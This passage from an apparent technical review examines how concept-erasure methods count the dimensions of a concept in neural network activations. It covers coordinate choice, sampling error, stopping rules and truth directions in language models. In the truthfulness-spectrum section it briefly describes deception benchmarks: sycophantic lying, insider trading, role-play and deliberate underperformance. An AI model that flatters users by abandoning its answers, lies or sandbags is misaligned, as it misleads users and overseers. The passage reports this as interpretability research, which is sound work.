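A modified procedure gives the same results in every coordinate system, but the researcher must choose a metric, a matrix G that defines lengths and angles for probe weights. The squared length of w is wᵀGw, and u and w are perpendicular if uᵀGw = 0. Ordinary Euclidean geometry uses G = I. If the columns of U are the deleted directions, and they are mutually perpendicular and have length one under G, the edit is T = I − UUᵀG.

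When the coordinates change from x to z = xA, three things have to change with them:

- The metric G becomes AᵀGA.
- The probe must return A⁻¹w wherever it previously returned w.
- The penalty on large weights must give the new weights the same value as the old ones. For example, wᵀw becomes w_zᵀAᵀAw_z.

The deleted directions are then A⁻¹U, and the new edit T_z satisfies

AT_z = A(I − A⁻¹UUᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀAᵀGA) = (I − UUᵀG)A = TA.

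So zT_z = (xT)A, which means that the edited activations are the same in both cases, written in two coordinate systems. Fitting the next probe is therefore the same problem in both systems, and the same argument applies to every later round. The scores, the removed rank and any count based on the scores are the same in both systems, provided the procedure breaks ties consistently.

The covariance matrix Σ is a convenient metric because the covariance of z is AᵀΣA, so a researcher can compute the correct new metric from the rewritten activations without knowing A. In the eight-dimensional test, the covariance metric gave a count of two for every map. In the contact data, it gave the same results under every map that Jin and colleagues tested it on, with an AUROC of 0.587 after one removal and 0.518 after ten. One removal with the covariance metric lowered the AUROC about as much as ten Euclidean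 removals in the original coordinates.

The guarantee requires the exact covariance of the sample. Researchers often adjust a noisy covariance matrix by moving it towards the identity or raising its smallest eigenvalues, and either adjustment usually breaks the guarantee. An unpenalised probe usually breaks it too if, once the first deletion has removed a dimension, the researcher chooses the solution whose weights have the smallest Euclidean norm.

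The theorem holds for any metric that gives every nonzero weight vector a positive length, not only for the covariance. Suppose one researcher starts with the coordinates (S, N) and another with (S + N, N). Each uses the Euclidean metric in their own coordinates and carries it over when using the other's. The first researcher gets a count of one in both coordinate systems, and the second gets two in both. Each count is independent of the coordinates, but the two counts disagree, so coordinate independence is not enough to show that the covariance, or any other metric, gives the correct count.

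The covariance depends on the inputs as well as the network. A different collection of photographs would generally give a different covariance, which would change which directions count as perpendicular. Whitening transforms activations so that they vary equally in every direction. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) similarly treats it as one possible choice of geometry.

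For yes-or-no concepts, the covariance count is as uninformative as the minimum removal rank. With an unpenalised least-squares probe, w = Σ⁻¹δ up to scale, so wᵀΣ points along δ. The first edit is then the same as LEACE's, and the procedure ends after one round. The covariance metric makes the count stable by making it equal to the rank of the cross-covariance.

### Does a trained network have its own geometry?

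An obvious objection is that nobody trained the sheared network. Training produces activations in particular coordinates, and the Euclidean distances between those activations are facts about the trained network. Jin and colleagues accept this and say researchers may study this geometry if they state that it is part of what they are measuring.

The design of transformers also supports the reply. Most of the activations in this literature come from the residual stream, the running vector that each block of a transformer reads and adds to. Many transformers normalise this vector with RMSNorm, which divides it by a multiple of its Euclidean length. *SliceGPT* (2024), a paper on compressing language models, uses the fact that rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match leaves the model's output unchanged. A general invertible map doesn't allow this, because such maps usually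 do not commute with normalisation (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). The computation in these models depends on Euclidean length, so a shear isn't merely a change of notation.

LayerNorm, an older alternative to RMSNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Even a rotation can therefore matter, unless one first rewrites the network in an equivalent RMSNorm form.

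Training may favour Euclidean geometry too. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), researchers disagree about whether measures of similarity between networks should ignore every invertible linear map. Some argue that they should, because the next linear layer can undo any such map. But *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) points out that rotating the inputs leaves the course of gradient descent unchanged, at least in the linear case, and recommends ignoring only orthogonal maps. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) found that orthogonal maps aligned separately trained image networks well, which is some evidence that Euclidean geometry recurs between training runs.

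Which coordinate changes leave the model's computation unchanged depends on where in the network the researcher takes the activations. Attention compares vectors called queries and keys by their dot products. Without rotary position encoding, one can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose, and every dot product stays the same. Yao and colleagues conclude that angles between keys are not a property of the function the model computes. Rotary encoding allows fewer of these matrices, but some of them still stretch the keys unevenly and change the angles.

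*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the final layer of a language model can also undergo an invertible change without affecting the predicted probabilities, provided the token vectors are changed to match. Cain made such a change in an image classifier. All its predictions stayed the same, but the average overlap between each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change was only 0.72, where 1 would mean identical sets. A Euclidean erasure count at that layer could change too, even though the network would compute the same function.

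Joseph and colleagues probed the residual stream, where the case for a native geometry is strongest. Even there, a researcher has to choose whether to standardize the coordinates first, which usually changes the angles between directions because it rescales each coordinate separately. When Jin and colleagues rescaled individual coordinates of the contact data by factors that varied tenfold and did not restandardize them, AUROC after ten removals rose from 0.599 to 0.809. Saying that a procedure used "the native basis" is therefore incomplete unless the preprocessing is also specified.

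According to Yao and colleagues, a geometric property that differs between networks computing the same function is specific to one set of weights and the training that produced them. They require researchers to show that a property is stable across random seeds and training runs before attributing it to anything more general. None of the published erasure counts for the video models was published with such a test.

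### Which claims survive

If new linear classifiers fail on the edited activations, INLP has achieved its original purpose of hiding the attribute from those classifiers, whatever coordinates the researcher used to make the edit. A change of coordinates undermines only the inference from the number of rounds to the number of dimensions in the concept.

Two of the video study's findings don't depend on the count. The first is that direction of motion becomes readable about a third of the way through the network. The second is the steering result at layer 8, which Joseph and colleagues checked with a separate evaluation probe, trained on 103 clips that they had not used for the steering probes. Steering with one to five probes left the evaluation probe's reading more than 50° from the target angle, while 20 probes reduced the error to 11.9°. This is evidence about the probe directions and coordinates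 they used. Other ways of steering might need fewer dimensions, because the evaluation probe has only two outputs and some two-dimensional change could set both.

Joseph and colleagues' claim that direction of motion and physical plausibility occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces needs more qualification. It rests partly on average angles of 69° to 75° between the two sets of probe directions, and only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve angles. They found that the overlap was no greater than for random subspaces of the same sizes, but those sizes came from the erasure counts. Near-orthogonality may still be a real feature of V-JEPA 2's Euclidean geometry, but an invertible linear change of coordinates could alter the angles without affecting what any linear probe can read.

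Jin and colleagues' evidence that this effect is possible is much stronger than their evidence about its size in practice. The theorems and the re-run use artificial data, and the re-run leaves out the original video activations and the steering experiment. The contact tests rely mainly on one version of V-JEPA 2 and a few maps chosen to stress the procedure. The labels are also imperfect, because whether a photograph counts as contact depends almost entirely on whether it contains a marked object.

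They had also reused the validation images to choose the layer and the penalty, and had evaluated 1,865 configurations on the official test images during the project. They therefore call the visual results exploratory and leave a confirmatory test to a future dataset. Repeating the original video experiment with raw, standardized and whitened activations, and across several training runs, would test the published counts more directly. It would show how much the count varies among coordinate systems that researchers might actually choose.

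## Sampling error, probe strength and the stopping rule

The proofs about the minimum removal rank use exact class averages, but researchers have to estimate these from a sample. The estimated direction is therefore slightly off the true one, and a refitted probe can use the class information that the deletion missed. The probe and the stopping rule also introduce errors, some of which raise the count of directions while others lower it.

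### How much an estimated direction misses

Jin and colleagues measured the first effect on artificial data. They drew activations with 1,024 independent standard normal coordinates and labeled each one by the sign of its first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate removes the concept completely, so the minimum removal rank is known to be one. They then estimated the mean-difference direction from n examples, half from each class, and deleted that direction instead. To measure how well the label could still be decoded, they trained a new logistic probe on 2,000 other examples and tested it on 2,000 more.

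The size of the error is easy to predict. The true class averages differ by 2√(2/π) ≈ 1.60 along the first coordinate and by zero along the rest. In a sample, though, the difference along each of the other coordinates has a variance of 4/n, and there are over a thousand of them. If θ is the angle between the estimated direction and the true one, then approximately

cos²θ = (2/π) / (2/π + d/n),

where d is the number of dimensions. Deleting the estimate leaves a share sin θ of the mean difference's length. A new probe with unlimited data would then have an AUROC of

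½ + (2/π) arcsin(sin θ/√2).

| Examples used to estimate the direction | Mean difference left | Best possible AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97% | 0.98 | 0.881 |
| 1,000 | 79% | 0.87 | 0.754 |
| 2,000 | 67% | 0.81 | 0.683 |
| 4,000 | 54% | 0.75 | 0.622 |
| 8,000 | 41% | 0.69 | 0.572 |
| True direction known | 0% | 0.50 | 0.499 |

This concept has only one direction, so the AUROC of 0.881 after one removal could be mistaken for strong evidence of a second copy. Even 8,000 examples are not many in 1,024 dimensions. By the formula, reducing the remaining mean difference to a tenth of its length would take about 160,000 examples.

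The new probe is also trained on a limited sample, so it misses part of the remaining information and scores lower than the best possible probe would. A poorly estimated deletion instead raises the score, because it leaves more information to decode.

The same dependence on sample size appears in V-JEPA 2. On the hand-contact photographs, AUROC after a LEACE edit fell from 0.876 to 0.647 as the sample used for the edit grew from 100 to 6,000. On video clips labelled by whether they end as a hand touches something, it fell from 0.927 to 0.626 as the sample grew from 100 to 4,000. Much of the decodability that remained after edits based on the smaller samples therefore came from estimation error. Nobody knows the true rank for these labels, so it is unclear how far the scores would fall with more data.

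### Three samples for three jobs

Jin and colleagues used separate samples to fit the removal, train the new probe and test it, as in their test of different coordinate systems. Fitting the removal and training the probe on the same examples hides the estimation error. After mean projection makes the class averages of a balanced sample equal, a logistic probe trained on that sample keeps all its weights at zero, and its test AUROC is exactly 0.500. Jin and colleagues treat that score as a check on the algebra because it would be the same for any concept.

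Training and scoring a probe on the same examples hides successful removal. In the coordinate test, the second sample had fewer than 500 images in 1,024 dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, an unpenalised linear probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones, so its score on those images would not show whether the concept was still decodable.

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, used a three-way data split to compare five ways of estimating a concept's subspace. They define retention as a probe's accuracy inside the subspace, and leakage as its accuracy on what remains after the subspace is deleted. Leakage measures residual decodability, and ideally it equals the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. They note that earlier work, including the papers that introduced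 R-LACE and LEACE, often estimated the subspace and trained the probe on the same data. LEACE guarantees no linear leakage in that case, but the guarantee doesn't extend to new examples.

| Model | Concept | Accuracy before removal | Leakage after LEACE | Most common class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gender | 99.1% | 58.6% | 53.5% |
| BERT | Profession | 74.7% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| BERT, further trained on professions | Gender | 96.1% | 68.5% | 53.5% |
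| BERT, further trained on professions | Profession | 84.1% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| HuBERT, a speech model | Speech sound | 87.8% | 29.6% | 7.8% |
| HuBERT, a speech model | Speaker | 79.9% | 54.4% | 2.7% |

Gender leakage in the original BERT is only five points above the baseline. Deleting the directions of a logistic regression instead left accuracy at 98.7%, so the choice of direction mattered far more here than sampling error.

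Leakage was higher after further training. Naowarat and colleagues suggest that this training may have made the representation more redundant. Redundancy alone is unlikely to explain the increase, because equal class averages prevent a linear predictor from recovering the label, however many copies of it there are. Further training may also have made the difference between the averages smaller relative to the noise, and so harder to estimate.

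The speaker result has a different cause. Naowarat and colleagues estimated the subspace from 40 people's speech, then trained and tested the probe on speech from 40 other people. Making the averages equal in one group doesn't make them equal in another. When they estimated the subspace from the probe's own training data, leakage fell to the 2.7% baseline.

They also estimated the subspace from 1,172 speakers. With 40 dimensions deleted, leakage was 39.7%, and they had to delete 700 of the 768 dimensions to reduce it to 3.7%. By then the error rate for recognising speech sounds had tripled, from 12.2% to 36.6%. For a concept with an open-ended set of classes, the number of dimensions to remove depends on whether the edit has to work for new classes too.

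### When accuracy falls below chance

In cross-validation, a researcher repeatedly trains a probe on most of the data and tests it on the rest. If the researcher first fits the direction removal to the whole dataset, the probe's accuracy can fall well below chance, as may have happened in the a/an study.

Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, proved this for mean projection and a classifier that picks the class with the nearer average. After the projection, both classes have the same average c. Take one example x out of its class of n examples, and the average of the others becomes

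c + (c − x)/(n − 1).

The average of x's own class has moved away from x, while the other class's average is still c, so the classifier assigns x to the wrong class, unless x equals c and the result is a tie. The same happens for every example, so accuracy is zero even though the averages were equal.

Johansson found similar behaviour when applying INLP with logistic regression to positive and negative reviews. With word-count representations, cross-validated accuracy fell to zero almost immediately. With BERT representations, it also fell far below chance, but this took more rounds, especially for larger datasets. Examples tended to lie closest to examples with the opposite label, most strongly when there were many more dimensions than examples.

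This arrangement carries information about the labels. Johansson divided the edited examples into two groups so that the members of each group were as unlike one another as possible. The groups often matched the original labels perfectly. The method worked even on random vectors with labels unrelated to them, so the removal itself had introduced the label information into the arrangement of the data.

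Below-chance accuracy satisfies a stopping rule that ends the loop when accuracy drops below some limit. The loop can then stop after one or two rounds even though a probe trained and tested on new examples would still find the concept, so the count is too low. A rule that requires accuracy within a narrow band around chance may also fail, because accuracy can jump from above the band to below it in a single round. Reversing the probe's answers doesn't fix this. Jin and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.447 on the touch clips after ten removals that used a covariance metric. They had fixed the sign of the scores on one half of the validation data and tested on the other, so they interpret the value as instability. Flipping the scores after seeing the result would have made the same instability look like evidence for the concept.

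Johansson notes that fitting the projection on data reserved for that purpose avoids the problem. Brain-imaging researchers reached a similar conclusion about confounds, such as brain size in a study that predicts gender from scans. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* reports that removing the confound from the whole dataset at once can produce below-chance accuracy, and that the bias disappears when the confound is removed within each round of cross-validation. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* also advises against fitting the removal to training and test data together.

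### Weak probes and unlucky rounds

A probe that penalises large weights too heavily can miss a concept that is still there. The penalty shrinks the probe's predictions towards the average label. If they shrink to a fraction s of their proper size, a probe that could have reached an R² of q reaches only

q(2s − s²).

Suppose a remaining direction could give an R² of 0.5. If the penalty added to its variance is nine times the variance itself, s is 0.1 and the measured R² is 0.095, so a loop with a cutoff of 0.1 would stop there. A penalty that suited the first round can therefore be too strong for a later one, when only low-variance directions remain.

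A probe can also be weak because its training ended too early. In the re-run of the video protocol on artificial angles, Jin and colleagues found that 9 of 20 unsheared runs with only 500 examples accepted a second probe, although one round should have been enough. None did with 1,000 or more. The training schedule is a more likely cause than sampling error, which is unlikely with only four coordinates per activation. With 500 examples in batches of 128, 100 passes give only about 400 updates. At the study's settings, Adam moves a weight by roughly 0.001 per update, or about 0.4 in total. The correct weights are 1, so the first probe probably kept much of its random starting direction, and deleting the probe's direction left part of the concept behind.

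The sheared data showed the opposite error. With a = 1, a second probe should pass the cutoff. It did in every run with 4,000 examples, but in only 15 of 20 runs with 1,000 examples and 8 of 20 with 500. At 500 examples, the sheared and unsheared data gave such similar results that we couldn't distinguish them by the count.

Scoring a probe on its own training data tends to make the loop run too long. In a sample with more examples than dimensions, the class averages nearly always differ slightly along every principal direction, and no two of the variances along those directions are exactly equal. The earlier result for unpenalised least squares, applied to the sample itself, then gives one round per dimension. A loop that stops only when the training weights reach zero will therefore delete the whole space, even if the labels are random.

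Chance errors in held-out scores usually shorten a long count more than they lengthen a short one, because a single bad score ends the loop. Suppose each probe has a 5% chance of missing the cutoff while the concept is still readable. If the misses are independent, a loop that should last 20 rounds has a 64% chance of stopping early. Once the concept is no longer readable, a 5% chance of passing by luck adds only about 0.05 rounds on average. In practice the misses aren't independent, because the loop usually reuses one test set, but one chance miss can still end it early.

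### Controls

Shuffling the labels shows how many rounds the procedure would report if there were no concept, provided the shuffled labels go through every step, including the removal. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) applies this principle to tests of language models' self-explanations. The shuffled-label directions go through the same estimation and intervention as the real ones, so any effect they have must come from the procedure.

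Kim and Lee's control for the a/an result isn't fully matched, because they shuffled the labels only after deleting the direction fitted to the real ones. That deletion equalized the class averages only for the real labels, so the shuffled runs couldn't reproduce the fall below chance. A matched control would shuffle the labels first, fit and delete a direction for the shuffled labels, and then train the second probe.

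The exception words, such as "hour" and "university", are a cleaner test because they weren't used to fit the direction. On these words, the second linear probe scored 73.2% for Llama, 61.0% for Qwen and 42.0% for Gemma, while always answering "consonant" would score about 71%. With only 41 to 50 words, these scores are uncertain by roughly 14 points either way. They are consistent with a count of one direction but can't rule out a modest residual.

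Shuffling the labels also shows how high an uninformative probe can score. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), a probe distinguished Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia with an AUROC of 0.670. Probes refitted to shuffled labels averaged 0.517 with a standard deviation of 0.106, so the result was not significant at the 5% level. The probe has to be refitted after each shuffle. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether a model has trained on benchmark questions, simulated data with no real effect. Resampling the questions while keeping the probe fixed gave false positives in 3.0% to 8.7% of cases, while shuffling the labels and refitting the probe gave 2.0% to 2.5%. The baseline and comparison samples also have to be the same size. The false-positive rate was 21.7% when the baseline used half as many questions as the comparison,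 and 6.7% when the sizes were equal.

A related control is to delete directions learned from shuffled labels and then test a probe for the real labels. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) uses such directions alongside random ones. This control measures how much deleting a fitted direction damages decoding in general, whereas running the whole removal loop on shuffled labels gives a baseline for the count of directions.

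Retuning the penalty at every round guards against the probe becoming too weak. When Jin and colleagues did this with ordinary Euclidean deletions, AUROC fell from 0.827 after one removal to 0.598 after ten on the contact photographs, and from 0.924 to 0.778 on the touch clips. A penalty left over from the first round therefore can't explain these declines.

For unequal classes, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies within each class) gives a more stable chance level. In Kim and Lee's training data about one token in five starts with a vowel sound. A probe that knows nothing and answers "vowel" a fraction g of the time has an accuracy of

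0.2g + 0.8(1 − g) = 0.8 − 0.6g,

which can be anything from 20% to 80%. Its balanced accuracy is 50% whatever g is. Raw accuracy alone therefore can't separate a probe whose answers are reversed from an uninformative one that says "vowel" too often.

The score at the stopping point also needs a confidence interval. A small sample can miss a real difference from chance, so a rule that stops when no difference is found undercounts dimensions in small samples. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, use statistical tests to decide when their iterative method should stop adding directions, which determines the number of dimensions assigned to each concept. The tests make the decision explicit, but the number of directions they detect can still depend on the sample size.

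Jin and colleagues tried a stricter rule on the contact data. It stops only when the whole 95% interval for AUROC lies between 0.45 and 0.55 for three removals in a row. With 100 validation images per class, the interval is about 0.16 wide even when the probe is exactly at chance, so it can't normally fit inside a band 0.10 wide. An 80% chance of reaching the correct verdict, the usual target for statistical power and the one that *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) uses, would take about 1,400 independent images for a single removal and more for three in a row. With too little data, the rule stops too late and the count is too high.

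Some runs reach the limit on rounds while their probes are still passing. Their true counts are unknown and could be much larger than the limit. In the artificial-angle test with a = 1 and 4,000 examples, 2 of 20 runs were still passing at the limit of eight rounds, so the average count of 5.75 is a lower bound. Jin and colleagues also report the share of runs that reached each round, which the limit doesn't distort. All runs reached round three, 85% reached round five, half reached round six and 20% reached round eight. If the video study's repeated count of 400 is also a limit, it should be reported as "at least 400".

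## What the later directions carry: copies, sub-concepts and correlates

If refitted probes still predict the concept when a researcher has enough data, a well-tuned probe and a sensible stopping rule, the later directions carry real information about the label. This could be a remnant of the variable the first probe used, a redundant copy of it, a distinct sub-concept under the same label, or another property that correlates with the label in the dataset. Tests on new data can distinguish some of these explanations, but not all.

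### What each explanation predicts

A remnant is the same variable mixed with more noise, left behind because the probe's direction differs from the mean difference. A probe that uses it is sensitive to changes in the noise. In the earlier example X = (S + 0.1N, 0.1N), the second probe measures S + 0.2N and is 93.7% accurate. On new data with ten times as much noise, the same probe measures S + 2N and its accuracy falls to 64.8%, while the first probe still recovers S exactly.

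A redundant copy is a second coordinate that stores the label, as in h = (y, y). Sub-concepts arise when one label covers several things. For example, "true" applies to statements about geography, arithmetic and ethics, and a network might use a different direction for each. A correlate is a separate property that helps predict the label in a particular dataset, as a person's profession helps predict their gender in a collection of biographies.

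| What the later probe reads | New examples of the kind it was trained on | Other kinds of example under the same label | Examples without the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remnant | Works if the noise is similar | Works if the noise is similar | Works |
| Copy | Works | Works if the network stores the copy there too | Works |
| Sub-concept | Works | Chance | Works on its own kind |
| Correlate | Works if the correlation holds | Works if the correlation holds | Chance, or below chance if the correlation is reversed |

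### Why a probe uses correlates it doesn't need

A probe can use a correlate even when the concept's own features are enough to predict the label. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for a probe that maximises the gap between the classes. In their setup, some coordinates of the activation depend only on the concept and others only on the network's main task, and the concept's coordinates alone separate the two classes perfectly. If the main-task coordinates also separate the classes for the examples closest to the boundary, the probe always gives the main-task coordinates some weight.

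For example, let the first coordinate m be the main-task feature and the second coordinate c the concept's own feature. Class 1 is split evenly between (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and class 0 between (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The sign of c always gives the class. The average of m is zero in both classes, so m has no overall correlation with the label, but its sign matches the class for the examples nearest the boundary.

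A probe that uses only c leaves those examples at a distance of 1 from its boundary. The probe (1, 1)/√2 puts every example at a distance of √2 ≈ 1.41, the largest margin any direction can achieve, so a support vector machine gives m and c equal weight. Deleting that direction moves (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to the origin, (−1, 3) to (−2, 2) and (1, −3) to (2, −2). Half the examples have lost their main-task feature, yet a refitted probe can still predict the concept with 75% accuracy. A second deletion moves every example to the origin. Deleting the mean-difference direction (0, 1) instead would have removed the concept in one step and left m unchanged.

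Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that the first round of INLP either mixes concept features with main-task features or damages the main-task features while leaving the concept features unchanged. Later rounds cannot undo this, and enough of them can reduce the activation to zero.

They also tested INLP on trained networks. On sentence pairs, the main task was to detect contradictions, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". They first trained a main-task classifier on examples that all had the same concept value, so that the concept could not help it predict the main-task label. They then froze the classifier and used INLP to remove the concept from the activations. The main-task and concept labels agreed for a fraction κ of the examples, where 0.5 means no correlation. On the sentence pairs, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance for every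 value of κ except 0.5. On two sets of tweets, it fell below 60% whenever the labels were correlated. This suggests that the correlation caused the drop on the sentence pairs, since general damage from deleting directions should have lowered accuracy at 0.5 too.

INLP's first author accepts that such constructions exist and that the method relies on correlations, but says that it works well in practice and that researchers can test how robust the deleted subspace is. He is probably right if the goal is to hide an attribute, because hiding gender requires removing profession too if profession reveals gender. But a researcher counting the dimensions of gender should exclude profession, and the number of rounds can't show how many of the deleted directions belonged to profession.

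Better removal methods don't solve this problem. If more of the examples in the toy case were near the boundary, m would correlate with the class overall, and the mean difference would tilt towards m. R-LACE, mean projection and LEACE would then remove part of m as well, because they target whatever linearly predicts the label.

### Truth and negation

Whether a statement is true has become the main test case for separating a concept from its correlates, because a single "not" reverses the truth of a sentence and changes little else. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, studied statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, along with their negations. They took 4,096-dimensional activations from layer 12 of the language model LLaMA3-8B and approximated each one as

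a = μ + τG + τpP.

Here μ is the average for the statement's dataset, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vectors G and P are fitted by least squares. G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements, with an AUROC of 0.98. P points from false to true for affirmative statements, but from true to false for negated ones.

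For the city statements, the product τp is 1 whenever the sentence pairs a city with the right country, as in "Paris is in France" (true) and "Paris is not in France" (false). P therefore carries a different variable from truth, but the two variables are identical for affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those cannot distinguish them.

The formula also predicts what happens when that probe meets a negation. The mean difference is 2(G + P) for affirmative statements and 2(G − P) for negated ones, and their dot product is

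4(|G|² − |P|²).

If G is longer than P, a mean-difference probe trained on affirmative statements will also tend to work on negated ones. If the two are equally long, its accuracy on negated statements will be near chance, and if P is longer, its predictions for them will be reversed.

To test whether truth has more than two dimensions, Bürger and colleagues removed both G and P and trained new directions on what was left. True and false city statements were still linearly separable, but a direction learned from them failed on other topics. They concluded that each topic has its own features that correlate with truth. When they added logical conjunctions ("both that … and that …") to the training data, the new direction also worked on conjunctions and disjunctions about other topics, so some of the remaining information wasn't tied to a single topic.

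The failure on other topics is weaker evidence than it looks, because the deletion partly guarantees it. G and P together span the average mean difference of the affirmative datasets and that of the negated ones. Deleting them sets both averages to zero. If rᵢ is the mean difference that remains for topic i, and all six topics contributed equally to the averages, then r₁ + … + r₆ = 0, and so

r₁·(r₂ + … + r₆) = −|r₁|².

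The direction left over for cities must therefore separate the other five topics slightly in reverse, on average. It could work on some of them only by doing worse on others. A fairer test would estimate G and P without the held-out topics, so that the deletion doesn't constrain the results on those topics.

The finding that city statements remain separable is also less surprising than it seems, because deleting an average direction removes all the class information from a topic only if the topic's own mean difference lies within the deleted plane. Bürger and colleagues found that two principal directions explained a little over 60% of the truth-related variance for affirmative and negated statements together, which leaves just under 40% outside them. They claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

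### Shared and specific directions across domains

Researchers have also disagreed about whether one truth direction works for very different kinds of task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a probe on each of several question-answering datasets. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and a probe worked on another dataset only when its direction was similar to that of the other dataset's probe. The paper concluded that different domains occupy perpendicular subspaces.

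Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and specific truth directions exist side by side. Their main experiments used layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 8,192 dimensions, and ten kinds of data:

- Five truth types, namely definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The first four have about 1,200 statements each, and ethical truth has 4,000.
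- Sycophantic lying, in which the model drops its own answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise.
- "Expectation-inverted" lying, in which the prompt asks for false statements, so that a true statement counts as the lie.
- Three existing tests of deception, covering insider trading, role-play and deliberate underperformance.

Probes trained on one of the five truth types worked well on the others, but failed on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five truth types. This score is far below chance, which is consistent with a reversed correlation, since factual truth is correlated with the label "lie" in that dataset. A single probe trained on all ten domains worked well on all of them.

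Ying and colleagues take the joint probe's success as evidence of a direction shared by every domain. That success shows that one direction can separate true from false in all the training domains, but not that the domains share a variable. If a model stored truth in a different coordinate for each of ten domains, the direction that sums the ten coordinates would still separate true from false in every domain. More generally, whenever the ten mean differences are linearly independent, some direction has the same positive dot product with all of them. Ying and colleagues recognise this possibility and suggest that the general directions may be combinations of specific ones. To rule it out, one would train a probe on nine domains and test it on the tenth. Sycophantic lying looks like a hard case for that test, since probes for the five basic truth types barely detect it.

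To find the specific directions, they developed stratified INLP:

1. Train a probe on all the domains together, delete its direction and repeat.
2. Do the same for groups of related domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth.
3. With all those shared directions gone, run INLP separately on each domain and keep four directions for each.

They test the specific directions after deleting 21 shared ones, but their counts of the shared directions are inconsistent. The numbers in the method description add up to 14, and those in a breakdown of the shared removals add up to 22.

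The first direction from the joint training had accuracies ranging from 0.85 on logical truth to 1.00 on insider trading. The next four were also accurate across domains. Most of the domain-specific directions stayed accurate on their own domain and were near chance on the others.

The shared directions look like remnants or copies, because they work across the domains used to find them. Their number is weak evidence of how many shared variables exist, since later INLP probes can keep finding the same variable for many rounds. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an example from probes for correctness in five language models. Removing one direction with R-LACE lowered AUROC from 0.77–0.94 to about 0.5 in every model, while 32 rounds of INLP left it at 0.58–0.75. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that INLP is not ideal for erasing a concept, but they chose it because it produces many accurate,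 mutually perpendicular directions.

The specific directions can't be copies of a general truth variable, because copies would work in every domain. They could be sub-concepts or correlates, but the deletion itself also makes poor transfer more likely, as it did for the city statements. If the joint probes have reached chance, the domains' remaining mean differences, weighted by the number of examples, add up to nearly zero. Average accuracy in the other domains then has to be close to chance. High accuracy within each domain is more informative, because it shows that the domains' mean differences do not all lie in the deleted subspace.

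Four directions per domain is also more than it takes to remove the differences between class means. Each domain has a yes-or-no label, so it has only one mean difference. Removing all ten mean differences would delete at most ten dimensions and, apart from sampling error, block every linear probe trained and tested within one domain. The rank of those ten vectors would measure sharing better than the number of INLP rounds does. The rank is one if all ten vectors lie along the same direction, and ten if they are linearly independent.

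Small cosine similarities don't show that domains use separate variables either. The probes for definitional and empirical truth were nearly perpendicular, yet the definitional probe scored 0.99 on empirical statements. Ying and colleagues compared probes with a version of cosine similarity that uses the covariance Σ of the test data:

uᵀΣw / √(uᵀΣu · wᵀΣw).

The correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The close fit is to be expected, because two probes that score the test examples alike will classify them alike. Unlike ordinary cosine similarity, though, this correlation stays the same when the coordinates of the activations change.

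Ying and colleagues also used LEACE to erase one of the five truth types and then retrained all the probes. The probes for the other types remained nearly perfect on their own data but failed on some of the domains where they had worked before. The domains where they failed depended on the type erased. Ying and colleagues then fitted a model in which groups of domains share subspaces, and it gave most weight to groups of three to six domains. The model assumes that erasing a type deletes every subspace the type uses, but LEACE removes only one dimension for a yes-or-no label. The pattern of failures suggests that domains partially overlap, but the fitted weights aren't counts of dimensions.

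### How the picture changes with layer and task

A dimension count for truth also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for simple statements about cities were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, their AUROC was close to zero from layers 4 to 10, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. They began to work on both kinds of statement in the middle layers.

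The lengths of G and P explain this well. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and G for about 10%, so the dot product 4(|G|² − |P|²) is negative, which predicts that the probe's answers will be reversed. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, which predicts a score near chance. In later layers, G dominates and the probe works on negations. Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12 of a closely related model, so their two-dimensional subspace may describe a brief stage at which G and P are equally strong, which is how Poulis and colleagues interpret it.

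They describe the early probes as picking up sentence polarity, meaning whether a statement is affirmative or negated. But polarity alone can't separate true affirmative statements from false ones. The early layers more likely carry whether the city and country match, which the network must combine with polarity to determine whether the sentence is true.

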